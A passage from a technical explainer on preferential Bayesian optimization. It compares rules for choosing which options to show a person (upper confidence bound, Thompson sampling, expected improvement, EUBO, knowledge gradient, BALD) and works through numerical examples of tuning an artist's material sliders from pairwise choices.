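Srinivas and colleagues set the weight with a formula that comes with a guarantee on cumulative regret. The weight rises slowly with each question because the guarantee must hold for every option in every round, and more rounds give more chances for an estimate to be badly wrong. In their test with 1,000 candidate points, the formula gives a weight of about 4.4 on the first question and 5.9 on the fiftieth. If the estimates for A, B and C never changed, the rule would switch from B to C at question 64.

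That seems like too much exploration for a person with limited patience. The researchers themselves got better results by dividing the square of the weight by 5, which gives weights of about 2.0 to 2.6. Stenger and colleagues also warn that weights chosen to guarantee convergence can lead to too much exploration in practice, and report that most people now use a fixed value.

### Thompson sampling

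Thompson sampling uses chance to decide when to explore. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials comparing two treatments. For a Gaussian process, the system draws one complete function at random from the posterior and shows the option where that function is highest:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \tilde f(x), \qquad \tilde f \sim p(f \mid \text{choices}).$$

A V, Shilton and colleagues (2024) list Thompson sampling, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound as standard rules in *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties*. On a continuous slider, the system can't draw a value for every setting, so it needs a method that produces a whole function at once. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes two such methods and treats the drawn function as an acquisition function that changes randomly with every question.

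The rule shows each option with a probability equal to the model's probability that it is the best. If the values of A, B and C are independent and the incumbent's value is exactly 1.0, a draw selects A 24% of the time, B 20% and C 4%. The other 52% of draws select the incumbent, and comparing it with itself would waste a question.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the benefit of Thompson sampling with three options that either succeed or fail each time. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. A greedy rule would always choose the first option, so it would never test whether the third is better. Adding occasional random choices would help, but half of the exploratory choices would go to the second option, which is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling chooses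 the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so nearly all of its exploration goes to the third option, which might turn out to be the best.

This rule probably works poorly when only a few questions can be asked. After a few questions about six sliders, most of the space is still unexplored, and a randomly drawn function is likely to have its maximum there. The person could then see a long series of unfamiliar options before the draws began to agree.

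### How the balance shifts as uncertainty shrinks

Expected improvement needs no schedule to move from exploration to exploitation. Suppose the estimates for A, B and C stay the same while further questions reduce all three uncertainties in proportion:

| Uncertainty | EI of A | EI of B | EI of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.024 |
| Halved | 0.0083 | 0.0116 | 0.00007 |
| Quartered | 0.00042 | 0.00005 | below $10^{-12}$ |

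At first B scores three times as high as A. After the uncertainties halve, B is only slightly ahead, and after they halve again, A scores nine times as high as B. The system switches from exploring to refining because there is no longer much chance that B is better than it looks. The upper confidence bound with $\kappa = 2$ also switches from B to A after the second halving, while maximum variance still chooses C.

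Numbers as tiny as those in the last row make it hard for a program to search for the highest score, because a surface that is almost exactly zero has too little slope to follow. Taking the logarithm of expected improvement restores a usable slope without changing the ranking. Stenger and colleagues recommend this version for problems with many dimensions and little noise.

Expected improvement also depends heavily on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the model's uncertainty about B is half what it should be, B's score falls from 0.120 to 0.012, and the system shows A instead. Overconfidence from a long length scale can therefore make the rule explore too little. Expected improvement also looks only one question ahead, so it doesn't count the value of an answer that would make later questions more useful. In a one-dimensional demonstration in the tutorial by Brochu and colleagues, it ignores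 a region once an improvement there seems unlikely, while the upper confidence bound returns to it.

Adding a margin $\xi$ to expected improvement makes the rule explore more. The tutorial reports experiments by Daniel Lizotte in which a constant margin of 0.01 worked well in almost all cases. Surprisingly, starting with a larger margin and reducing it did not help.

### When the incumbent's value is only an estimate

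The improvement formulas treat $\mu_{\max}$ as the incumbent's true value. Stenger and colleagues therefore warn against using standard expected improvement with noisy measurements, although they add that its popularity in robotics suggests it may often be fine. Learning from choices makes the problem worse, because $s(x)$ then includes uncertainty about the overall level of $f$.

In the slider example, the incumbent after question 1 is 0.20, with an estimated value of 0.46. The standard formula gives an expected improvement of 0.354 for the setting 0.21 and only 0.210 for 0.80, the true best setting. The system would therefore ask the person to compare two almost identical materials, and would learn almost nothing. The uncertainty at 0.21 is large (0.89), but nearly all of it is shared with 0.20, so it has little bearing on which of the two is better.

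The remedy is to replace $s(x)$ with the standard deviation of the difference between the option and the incumbent $x^+$:

$$s_\Delta(x) = \sqrt{s^2(x) + s^2(x^+) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x), f(x^+)]}.$$

This is 0.10 at 0.21 and 1.34 at 0.80. The expected improvements become 0.038 and 0.334, so the system explores. With $\kappa = 2$, the upper confidence bound is 2.24 at 0.21 and 1.99 at 0.80, which leads to the same error as the uncorrected formula. Thompson sampling avoids this error because raising or lowering a whole function doesn't move its peak.

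The artist's tool used the uncorrected formula. Its four fixed opening questions may have limited the damage by spreading the first comparisons across the space.

### Drawn to the corners

Rules that put a lot of weight on uncertainty have the opposite problem, because a Gaussian process is usually most uncertain at the edges of the space. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, trace this to geometry. An option in the middle of a slider can have informative neighbours on both sides, but an option at the end can have them on only one. Each slider halves the neighbourhood of a corner, so with six sliders a corner has 1/64 of a central option's neighbourhood.

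In *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026) measured the effect on a confidence-bound search with a weight of 4. In three dimensions, the corner regions made up 2.5% of the space but received 60% of the first five evaluations after the starting points. The interior made up 35% of the space and received 2%. The effect was negligible at a weight of 1.

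The standard rule's bias helps if the best option is near a corner. In the same three-dimensional test, when the best option was near a corner, the standard rule found it in 83% of runs, while three versions that reduced the bias found it in 17% to 33%. When the best option was in the interior, the standard rule found it in 19% of runs and those versions in 50% to 69%.

For the artist, a corner is a material with every slider at its minimum or maximum, and people rarely want such a material. Six sliders have 64 corners, more than his budget of 50 questions. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) finds that visiting the boundary is most wasteful when the kernel is local, because each visit then reveals almost nothing about the rest of the space.

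There are at least two ways to correct the bias. Bånkestad and Sjölund multiply $s(x)$ by a factor that is smaller near the edges and leave the model's predictions unchanged. *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017) instead changes the model by adding artificial observations that the function gets worse towards the boundary. That would be a bad assumption for a slider such as shininess if the artist wants a perfect mirror.

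### Which rule works best

No rule performs best on every problem. On temperature readings from 46 sensors, Srinivas and colleagues found that expected improvement and the upper confidence bound performed about equally well and clearly beat the other rules. On traffic data and simulated functions, probability of improvement did as well as those two. Stenger and colleagues cite a comparison on ten simulated controllers in which the upper confidence bound did slightly worse than expected improvement.

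These rules may explore too much. De Ath and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which usually picks the option with the highest posterior mean and occasionally picks one at random. On ten problems with one to ten dimensions, it generally did at least as well as expected improvement and the upper confidence bound. It did better than both on the higher-dimensional problems, especially when few evaluations were allowed.

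This seems to contradict the argument by Russo and colleagues that random exploration is wasteful, but their argument is about a few options that the system can try hundreds of times, so that it soon learns which ones to rule out. With six sliders and 50 questions, the system can rule out very little, and looking for the most uncertain option may just lead it to extreme slider settings. All of these comparisons used numerical measurements, so they are only indirect evidence about choices. Still, they suggest that a system with many sliders would serve an artist better by mostly refining what he already likes.

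## Choosing which options to compare

Each of the six rules scores a single option, so the system still has to choose a second option to show beside it. A choice shows only which of the two the person values more, so what the system learns about a new option depends on what it already knows about the other one. With numerical measurements, the system could measure the new option alone.

Suppose the artist has compared one material with a dozen others and preferred it every time. If the system could measure values directly, it would gain little by measuring this one again. When it learns from comparisons, though, showing this material beside a new one is useful, because if the new one wins, it is probably the best so far. If the system shows two new materials instead, the winner could still be worse than his current favorite.

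### Keeping a good option in view

The artist's tool handled this by always showing the incumbent alongside the option with the highest expected improvement over it. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar rule from 2014 for personalising hearing aids, which keeps whichever option the person picked last. The two rules can differ when the person makes mistakes, since the last option picked may not be the one with the highest estimated value.

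Keeping one option also saves effort when each option takes time to try. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) adapts an automated car's trajectory planner to one person's taste, where each comparison requires a physical experiment. If the passenger can remember how the kept option felt, each comparison needs only one new drive.

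The drawback is that the person has already seen half of the options they are shown. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) also criticises the artist's tool for choosing comparisons greedily, which can lead it to exploit too much.

### Modelling the comparison itself

González and colleagues put the Gaussian process on pairs of options instead of single options, so that it directly estimates the probability that $x$ beats $x'$. They then rate each option by its soft-Copeland score, which is its average chance of beating an option drawn at random from the whole space:

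$$C(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Vol}(X)} \int_X P(x \succ x')\, dx'.$$

If the chance of winning depends only on the difference in value, the option with the highest score is also the one the person values most. The researchers built three rules on this model.

The pure exploration rule shows the pair whose win probability is most uncertain, which needn't be the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. If the artist values two materials equally, he will pick each half the time, however often he sees them. A rule that chose the pair with the least predictable answer could keep showing him those two forever. But after enough answers it becomes clear that the probability is about a half, so the pure exploration rule switches to other pairs.

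Copeland expected improvement calculates how much the highest score would rise after each of the two possible answers, then averages the two increases, weighted by each answer's probability. This requires refitting the model for both answers to every candidate pair, which was so slow that the researchers ran the method on only one test function, where it exploited too much.

Duelling Thompson sampling draws a random function from the model and selects the option with the highest soft-Copeland score under that function. It then chooses the opponent against which that option's chance of winning is most uncertain. On four test functions with one or two dimensions and a budget of 200 comparisons, it did better than the other rules, including the one from the artist's tool.

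The same tests show how much the kernel contributes. On one of the two-dimensional functions, a method that treated about 900 settings as unrelated had to try each of them before it started to improve. The researchers ran it for 4,000 rounds and compared its results with those of duelling Thompson sampling after 200.

The approach is hard to extend to more sliders, because a pair of options has twice as many dimensions as a single option. The artist's six sliders would become twelve dimensions. Astudillo and colleagues add that averaging over the whole space to get the score becomes intractable even for a moderate number of dimensions. Duelling Thompson sampling also does not use estimated value when it picks the opponent, so the person may often see a promising option next to a poor one.

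### Rules borrowed from parallel experiments

A laboratory that can run several experiments at once needs a rule for choosing a batch. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) adapts two such rules to work with choices. One motivating example is food. People often have to taste it soon after it is made, so it is easiest to prepare a small batch and have someone judge it all at once.

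Batch Thompson sampling draws a separate random function for each place in the query and fills that place with the function's highest option. Batch expected improvement scores the whole query. For two options, its score is

$$qEI(x_1, x_2) = E\big[\max\big(0,\ \max\{f(x_1), f(x_2)\} - \mu_{\max}\big)\big],$$

the expected amount by which the better of the two exceeds the incumbent's estimated value.

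This score makes sense if the system will measure both options, because the measurements will show whether either is an improvement. A choice between two new options shows only which of them is better. An incumbent whose value is already well known also adds little to batch expected improvement, because it can't exceed its own estimate by much. Pairs chosen by this score therefore tend to leave out the incumbent, even though the person's choice can show whether a new option is an improvement only if the incumbent is in the pair.

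### The expected utility of the best option

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed a score designed for choices from the start. They were studying slow experiments with several outcomes, such as vehicle designs tested for safety, in which an engineer says which of two sets of outcomes is better. Astudillo and colleagues later applied the score to the search for a person's most valued option. They call it the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

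$$EUBO(x_1, x_2) = E\big[\max\{f(x_1), f(x_2)\}\big].$$

The formula extends to queries with more than two options by taking the maximum over all of them. This general version is called qEUBO. Unlike batch expected improvement, it doesn't subtract the incumbent's value or replace negative results with zero. Including a good incumbent in a query therefore raises the query's score, even if the incumbent's value is certain.

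For two options and a Gaussian model, EUBO has an exact formula. Let $\Delta = \mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)$, and let $s_\Delta$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. Since the larger value equals $f(x_2)$ plus any amount by which $f(x_1)$ exceeds it,

$$EUBO(x_1, x_2) = \mu(x_2) + \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s_\Delta}\right) + s_\Delta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s_\Delta}\right).$$

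The last two terms are the expected improvement of $x_1$ over $x_2$, calculated with the corrected uncertainty that stopped the system from comparing 0.20 with 0.21 on the slider, so EUBO includes this correction automatically. After question 1, EUBO is 0.79 for comparing 0.20 with 0.80, but only 0.50 for comparing 0.20 with 0.21.

If two options have the same estimated value $\mu$, the formula reduces to $\mu + 0.40\, s_\Delta$. Close variations have a small $s_\Delta$ because their values rise and fall together, so a pair of them scores well only when both have high estimated values.

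Options A, B and C from the earlier example show how the two scores differ. The incumbent is now worth exactly 1.0, and the values of A, B and C are independent. For A with B, $\Delta$ is 0.7 and $s_\Delta$ is 1.02, so EUBO is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.754 + 1.02 \times 0.315 = 1.05$. For the incumbent with B, EUBO is 1.0 plus B's expected improvement of 0.12, or 1.12. The last column gives the expected value of the option the system would recommend after an error-free answer.

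| Pair | EUBO | Batch expected improvement | Expected value of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent and A | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Incumbent and B | 1.12 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Incumbent and C | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| A and B | 1.05 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| A and C | 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

EUBO chooses the pair of the incumbent and B, which is also the best pair by the last column. Batch expected improvement chooses A and B. There is a 25% chance that the person picks B, in which case B's estimate rises to 1.46 and the system recommends it. If they pick A, its estimate rises only to 0.92, so the system still recommends the incumbent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.11.

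Batch expected improvement therefore loses only about 0.01 here, because A is so close to the incumbent that it is almost as good a benchmark. Without A, the rule would do much worse, because it would compare B with C, and neither answer could change the recommendation. B's estimate would be 0.44 if B won, and C's would be 0.24 if C won, both far below the incumbent's.

The pair with the highest EUBO doesn't always include the incumbent, so a rule that always shows the incumbent can miss a better question. Suppose two other options each had an estimated value of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 1.0. EUBO would be 1.46 for the two together and 1.35 for either one paired with the incumbent. Whichever won would have a new estimate of 1.46, well above the incumbent's, so the system wouldn't need to compare it with the incumbent.

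### Why EUBO finds the most useful question

Lin and colleagues prove that if the person makes no mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the best final question. The best question is the one that gives the highest expected value, written $V$, for the option recommended afterwards, as in the last column of the table. Astudillo and colleagues extend the proof to questions with more than two options. The proof has two steps.

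1. $V$ is at least as high as EUBO for every pair. After the answer, the system could simply recommend the option the person picked, whose value is on average exactly EUBO. It recommends something else only if that has a higher estimate.

2. $V$ for any pair is no higher than EUBO for some other pair, made up of the options the system would recommend after each of the two answers. The better of those two is always worth at least as much as the one that the system actually recommends. For A with B, the two recommendations are B and the incumbent, and their EUBO of 1.12 is indeed above 1.11.

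Therefore, no pair can have a higher $V$ than the highest EUBO, and the pair with the highest EUBO has a $V$ equal to it. For other pairs, EUBO can be far below $V$, as it is for B with C.

The proof uses an idea that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier published in 2010. They studied sets of recommendations from which a person can keep their favourite option, and showed that the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about if the person answers without error. This removes part of the conflict between exploring and exploiting, because the most informative pair is also the one whose better option is expected to please the person most.

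EUBO doesn't remove the conflict entirely. Like expected improvement, it looks only one question ahead. It also counts only the better of the two options, although someone comparing avocado toast recipes has to eat both.

### What happens when the person makes mistakes

With noisy answers, the pair with the highest EUBO may no longer be the best question. Lin and colleagues limit the damage with a bound. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each option, that pair satisfies

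$$V_\sigma(x_1, x_2) \ge \max V_0 - C\sigma, \qquad C = \frac{e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.43,$$

where $V_\sigma$ is the expected value of the recommendation with noise and $V_0$ is the same quantity without it.

The bound exists because a person who picks the worse of two options loses the difference in value, but the larger that difference is, the less likely they are to make the mistake. The expected loss is at most about $0.24\sigma$, which occurs when the difference is about $1.1\sigma$, so the published constant is looser than necessary.

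In the example, the best error-free question raises the expected value of the recommendation by 0.12. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound guarantees that EUBO's choice raises it by at least 0.08. With noise of variance 1 on the difference, as in the earlier examples, $\sigma$ is 0.71 and the permitted loss is 0.30. This exceeds the 0.12 gain, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

Astudillo and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for the logistic model of choice, with the scale of the logistic noise in place of $\sigma$. Its constant is 0.28 for two options, 0.60 for four and 0.81 for six. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of options grows, though the actual loss may not grow as fast.

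### How batch expected improvement can get stuck

The example with B and C involved a single useless question, but Astudillo and colleagues prove, using an example with only four options, that batch expected improvement can produce useless questions forever. In the artist's terms, his current material is worth exactly 0 and another he has already rejected is worth −1. The other two are new and from the same family. If the family suits him, one is worth 1 and the other ½; otherwise, one is worth −½ and the other −1. The system's model leaves open which new material is better, and gives a probability below one third that the family suits him.

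If the family has a 0.3 probability of being good, batch expected improvement is 0.3 for the two new materials together, because one of them is worth 1 when the family is good. It is 0.225 for the current material and one new material, because that new material might be the one worth ½. The system therefore shows the two new materials.

His answer is evidence about which new material is better, but it is equally likely whether the family is good or bad. The system still assigns a 0.3 probability to the family being good, so it shows the same pair again. As it learns which new material is better, the score for pairing that material with the current one approaches 0.3 without reaching it. The system recommends the current material for ever, and its expected simple regret stays at 0.3.

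EUBO avoids this problem. It is 0.225 for comparing the current material with a new one, but −0.05 for comparing the two new ones, because it includes the likely case in which both are bad. The system therefore compares a new material with the current one and learns whether the family is any good.

In the same setting, with a finite list of options and two per query, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the expected simple regret of a search using EUBO is $o(1/n)$, meaning that the regret shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of questions $n$ grows. They show this by tracking the entropy of the system's beliefs about how the person ranks all the options. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the ranking is certain.

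Whenever the current recommendation might be wrong, both options in EUBO's chosen pair have some chance of being the better one. The answer then reduces the expected entropy by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. The entropy starts at a finite level and can't fall below zero, so these probabilities have a finite sum over infinitely many questions. Expected simple regret is at most a constant times this probability, so it has a finite sum too. Since it also never rises with further answers, it shrinks faster than $1/n$.

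This guarantee is about very long runs. Suppose there are 100 options, the largest difference in value is ten times the smallest, and the person picks the better option at least 90% of the time. The steps of the proof give an upper bound of about 490,000 on the expected number of rounds with a wrong recommendation. The proof also requires the person to beat chance by some fixed margin on every pair, which the usual probit model doesn't satisfy when two options can be almost equally good. For a search with 50 questions, the example of getting stuck is more useful than the rate of convergence.

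### How EUBO performed in tests

Astudillo and colleagues compared EUBO with batch expected improvement, batch Thompson sampling, random queries and two other rules on six problems with four to seven dimensions. All the users in these tests were simulated, but two problems drew on real judgements. One used people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. For the other, people saw 100 pairs of randomly generated particle animations and chose the one in each pair that looked more like fire. The researchers then fitted a model to these choices and used it as the simulated user.

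After some random starting queries, each rule chose 150 more. With two options per query, EUBO did best on every problem except the design of a car cab. It also stayed ahead on the three problems tested at different noise levels, where the simulated person made mistakes on 10%, 20% or 30% of comparisons between very good options. Its lead was largest at the lowest noise level, as the theory suggests.

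Batch expected improvement did about as well as EUBO at first, but later tended to stall. To reproduce the problem, the researchers started a search on a seven-dimensional function with many comparisons between one good option and random alternatives. Batch expected improvement then made little progress, while EUBO kept finding better options. Many real searches start this way, with a product already in use that someone wants to improve.

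EUBO took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each query, which is a long wait for the person answering. The researchers suggest preparing a next query for each possible answer while the person is still looking at the current query.

### Two options or more

A choice among four options can carry two bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two. Whether the extra options help seems to depend on what one measures. Siivola and colleagues found no clear difference between queries with two to six options. Astudillo and colleagues found that four options were clearly better than two, but going from four to six helped less, and not on every problem.

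Astudillo and colleagues present this as a contradiction, but the two papers measure progress differently. Siivola and colleagues plot it against the number of options shown, so ten queries with four options count the same as twenty with two. Astudillo and colleagues plot it against the number of queries. If progress per option shown is roughly constant, showing more options per query will reduce the number of queries needed.

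The right number therefore depends on whether the person's effort goes into examining the options or choosing among them. The artist can take in four materials almost as quickly as two, so four may suit him, but four recipes take twice as much cooking and eating as two. Reading is also slow. In Lin and colleagues' pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, comparing two sets of four to nine numerical results took 8 to 13 seconds on average. At that rate, 50 comparisons would take 7 to 11 minutes.

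In a longer query, the person can probably just pick the best option instead of ranking them all. Siivola and colleagues found that picking the best of four worked almost as well as ranking all four, and that the choice of acquisition function mattered more. But longer queries didn't solve the problem of noise. On real data about people's preferences for sushi and candy, all of the team's methods barely beat random search.

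### Calculating the value of a question exactly

EUBO ignores the person's mistakes when it scores the next question. The knowledge gradient takes them into account. It is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after one more answer:

$$KG(x_1, x_2) = P(x_1 \succ x_2)\max_x E[f(x) \mid x_1 \succ x_2] + P(x_2 \succ x_1)\max_x E[f(x) \mid x_2 \succ x_1] - \max_x \mu(x).$$

The knowledge gradient is $V$ minus the estimated value of the current recommendation, so for a person who chooses without error, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. Researchers had thought the exact knowledge gradient was too hard to compute for choices, because the updated distribution isn't Gaussian. Wu and Gardner showed that their formula for $\mu_{\text{new}}(x)$ is enough to compute it.

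For every pair it considers, a computer still has to find the best recommendation after each possible answer. Wu and Gardner's method searches for four options at once: the two to show and the one it would recommend after each of the two possible answers. It then discards the recommendations. With six sliders, it searches over 24 numbers, compared with 12 for EUBO.

In the example with the incumbent worth 1.0, noise in the person's choices makes a question much less valuable. If the noise on the difference has variance 1, the person chooses B over the incumbent with probability 29%, and that choice raises B's estimated value to only 1.04. The knowledge gradient of this pair is 0.012, a tenth of what it would be without noise. The other five pairs have a knowledge gradient of exactly zero, because no single answer would raise any option's estimate above 1.0.

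Those zeros show a weakness of looking only one question ahead. Several answers together might show that A is better than the incumbent, but this method assigns no value to the first one. The problem is probably milder with continuous sliders, where almost any answer shifts the estimated best setting a little.

Wu and Gardner tested the exact knowledge gradient against EUBO, random queries and a version of batch expected improvement that uses logarithms. They set the noise so that a simulated person misjudged either 10% or 30% of comparisons between options in the top 1% of the space. With 10% errors, the knowledge gradient beat all three other methods on five of the six functions, and with 30% errors it remained competitive.

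More surprisingly, batch expected improvement was competitive with both EUBO and the knowledge gradient, even though Wu and Gardner used it in its original form, designed for numerical measurements. This doesn't contradict the proof that it can get stuck, because that proof assumes the incumbent's value is known exactly. A system that learns only from choices usually remains uncertain about the overall level of the valuation function, and so about the incumbent's value. That uncertainty can lead the rule to keep showing the incumbent or something close to it. With a budget of 50 questions, the search may well end before the rule gets stuck, unless the search starts with an option the person already knows well.

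EUBO is the method that narrowly beat the knowledge gradient in the two-dimensional case study described earlier. Once it had found the right region, it placed its two options close together near the estimated best. This worked well because the simulated person never made a mistake. An artist would often have to guess between two nearly identical materials, so the knowledge gradient's wider spacing might suit him better.

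## Learning the whole valuation function

EUBO and the knowledge gradient choose questions that improve the final recommendation, so they reveal little about options the system is unlikely to recommend. If a technical limit later ruled out every setting above 0.2 in the slider example, the system would have to ask more questions.

In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) point out that safety rules may cap the intensity of a car's warning vibrations, and that a driver must be able to tell a lane warning from a collision warning. Knowing only the driver's favourite vibration doesn't help much with either requirement. With an estimate of the whole valuation function, the system can pick the best vibration within any limit, or several good ones that feel different, without asking the driver anything more.

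Robots need the whole function when their surroundings change. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) notes that finding the single best movement is enough only if the robot always works in the same environment. Recommender systems also need the whole function because, as *DT-PBO* (2025) observes, they require accurate predictions for every item.

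Sometimes researchers want to learn the whole valuation function for its own sake. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to know why people walking in a robotic exoskeleton prefer some gaits to others, and whether different people like the same ones. Sometimes nobody knows yet how the function will be used, which is one of the reasons Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) give for their rule in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*.

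### The information in an answer

Let $D$ be the choices so far and $y$ the person's answer to the next query. The query's information gain about $f$ is the entropy of the system's beliefs about $f$ now, minus the entropy it expects after hearing the answer:

$$IG = H[f \mid D] - E_y\, H[f \mid D, y].$$

This is awkward to compute. On a continuous slider $f$ has infinitely many values, so its entropy isn't well defined, and the system would have to refit the model for both possible answers to every query it considers. Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by rearranging the formula:

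1. The information gain equals the average of $\log_2 \frac{p(f \mid y, D)}{p(f \mid D)}$ over all plausible functions and answers. This is how much the answer raises the probability of the true function, on a logarithmic scale.
2. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals $\frac{p(y \mid f)}{p(y \mid D)}$, which involves only the probabilities of answers.
3. Averaging the logarithms of the top and bottom separately gives two entropies of the answer:

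$$IG = H[y \mid D] - E_f\, H[y \mid f].$$

The entropy $H[y \mid D]$ is the system's uncertainty about what the person will pick. The average $E_f\,H[y \mid f]$ is the person's own uncertainty, or how random their answer would still be if the system knew $f$. The best question is one that the system can't predict but the person can answer confidently. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it favours questions on which the plausible functions confidently predict different answers.

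For the Gaussian process model, let $m$ be the expected difference in value between the two options and $v$ the variance of that difference. If the noise on the difference has variance 1, then

$$IG(x, x') = h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right)\right) - E_z\big[h(\Phi(m + \sqrt{v}\,z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The average over $z$ has no exact formula, but Houlsby and colleagues found a very close approximation:

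$$E_z\big[h(\Phi(m + \sqrt{v}\,z))\big] \approx \frac{C}{\sqrt{v + C^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(v + C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04.$$

### Two questions with the same predicted answer

Before the first question on the slider, every setting has an estimated value of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer to any query. The information gains are still very different. With a length scale of 0.1, as before:

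| Settings compared | Variance of the difference | System's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 and 0.81 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system can't predict the choice between 0.20 and 0.80 because it has no information about either setting. The person probably has a preference, and would pick the better setting 80% of the time on average. The choice between 0.80 and 0.81 is unpredictable because the person hardly cares, and would pick the better setting only 53% of the time. If the system shows 0.80 twice, each answer is equally likely under any valuation function, so the two entropies are equal and the information gain is zero.

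Maximum variance gives all three queries the same score of 2, because the variance $s^2(x)$ is 1 at every setting and the rule adds it up over the two options. The rule leaves out the person's uncertainty. This does no harm with numerical measurements if the noise is the same everywhere, because the amount to subtract would be the same for every option. With choices, however, the person's uncertainty can range from 0 to 1 bit.

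Houlsby and colleagues tested a related rule, maximum entropy sampling, which picks the question whose answer the system is most uncertain about, regardless of how uncertain the person is. It did poorly on a dataset with a block of noisy points, whose answers stay unpredictable no matter how often they are asked for. On datasets with little noise, it often did as well as BALD.

BALD can make the same mistake if the model underestimates the noise. If the model assumes that the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the comparison between 0.80 and 0.81 appears to provide 0.28 bits of information, about 60 times the correct figure. If a person never makes mistakes, their uncertainty is always zero, so any question with a 50% chance of either answer provides a full bit, however similar the two options are.

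BALD also ignores how much the person likes the options. After the person preferred 0.20 to 0.50 in question 1, the information gain is 0.37 bits for comparing 0.20 with 0.80 and 0.41 bits for comparing 0.00 with 0.80. BALD would therefore choose the second pair, leaving out the setting the person just picked, because question 1 already provided some information about it. EUBO scores the same two pairs at 0.79 and 0.59, so it would choose the first pair, which includes 0.20.

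Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods, including random questions, on both classification and preference data. BALD was the best or among the best on every dataset. On the classification tasks, the other methods needed more data on average to reach the same accuracy. BALD sometimes did badly in the first few questions, perhaps because the kernel's parameters were fixed in advance. They suggest asking the first few questions at random.

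They also measured how much information is lost when each approximation selects a question other than the best one. On a medical classification task, the loss was only 0.2% for their formula for the person's uncertainty, about 7% for expectation propagation, and about 40% for the Laplace approximation. The losses may be different for choices, but Laplace's is a reason for caution about the studies of mini-golf, vibrations and walking described below, which all used it.

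### Questions people find easy

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) shows what happens when a robot ignores the person's uncertainty. A household robot is learning how fast to move when it picks up plates, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would eliminate half of the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

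The robot in this example uses volume removal, a popular rule that chooses queries to eliminate as many candidate valuation functions as possible with each answer. For two options, a query's score depends only on the predicted probability of each answer, and it is highest when both are 50%. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same option twice therefore gets the highest possible score. The rule had worked in practice only because the programs searching for the highest-scoring query usually got stuck on a lower-scoring one.

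They then compared volume removal with information gain in a study with 15 people who watched simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in shuffled order, without knowing which rule had produced which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. This seems to be a rare case in which questions that are easier for the person are also better for learning, because a question that is hard to answer also gives the system little information.

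The agreement is limited because the rule estimates difficulty from a model of how people choose, which can wrongly rate a hard question as easy. The rule also maximises information, with ease only as a by-product. Comparing his favourite material with one he hates would be very easy for the artist, but the system would rarely ask him to do it because it can already predict the answer.

BALD looks only one question ahead, because finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable. A bound from Bıyık and colleagues implies that, when the system chooses from a finite list of queries, this approach can gain at least 95% of the information in the best series by asking three times as many questions. Tripling the number of questions is hard to do, though, when a person will answer only 50.

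### Do the maps predict what people choose?

The robot in that study assumed that value was a weighted sum of a few features, so it couldn't represent a peak in the middle of a slider. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used information gain with a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum. Ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately scored the targets from 2 to 9, and the robot, which didn't know where the targets were, had to learn from their choices between shots of different speeds and angles.

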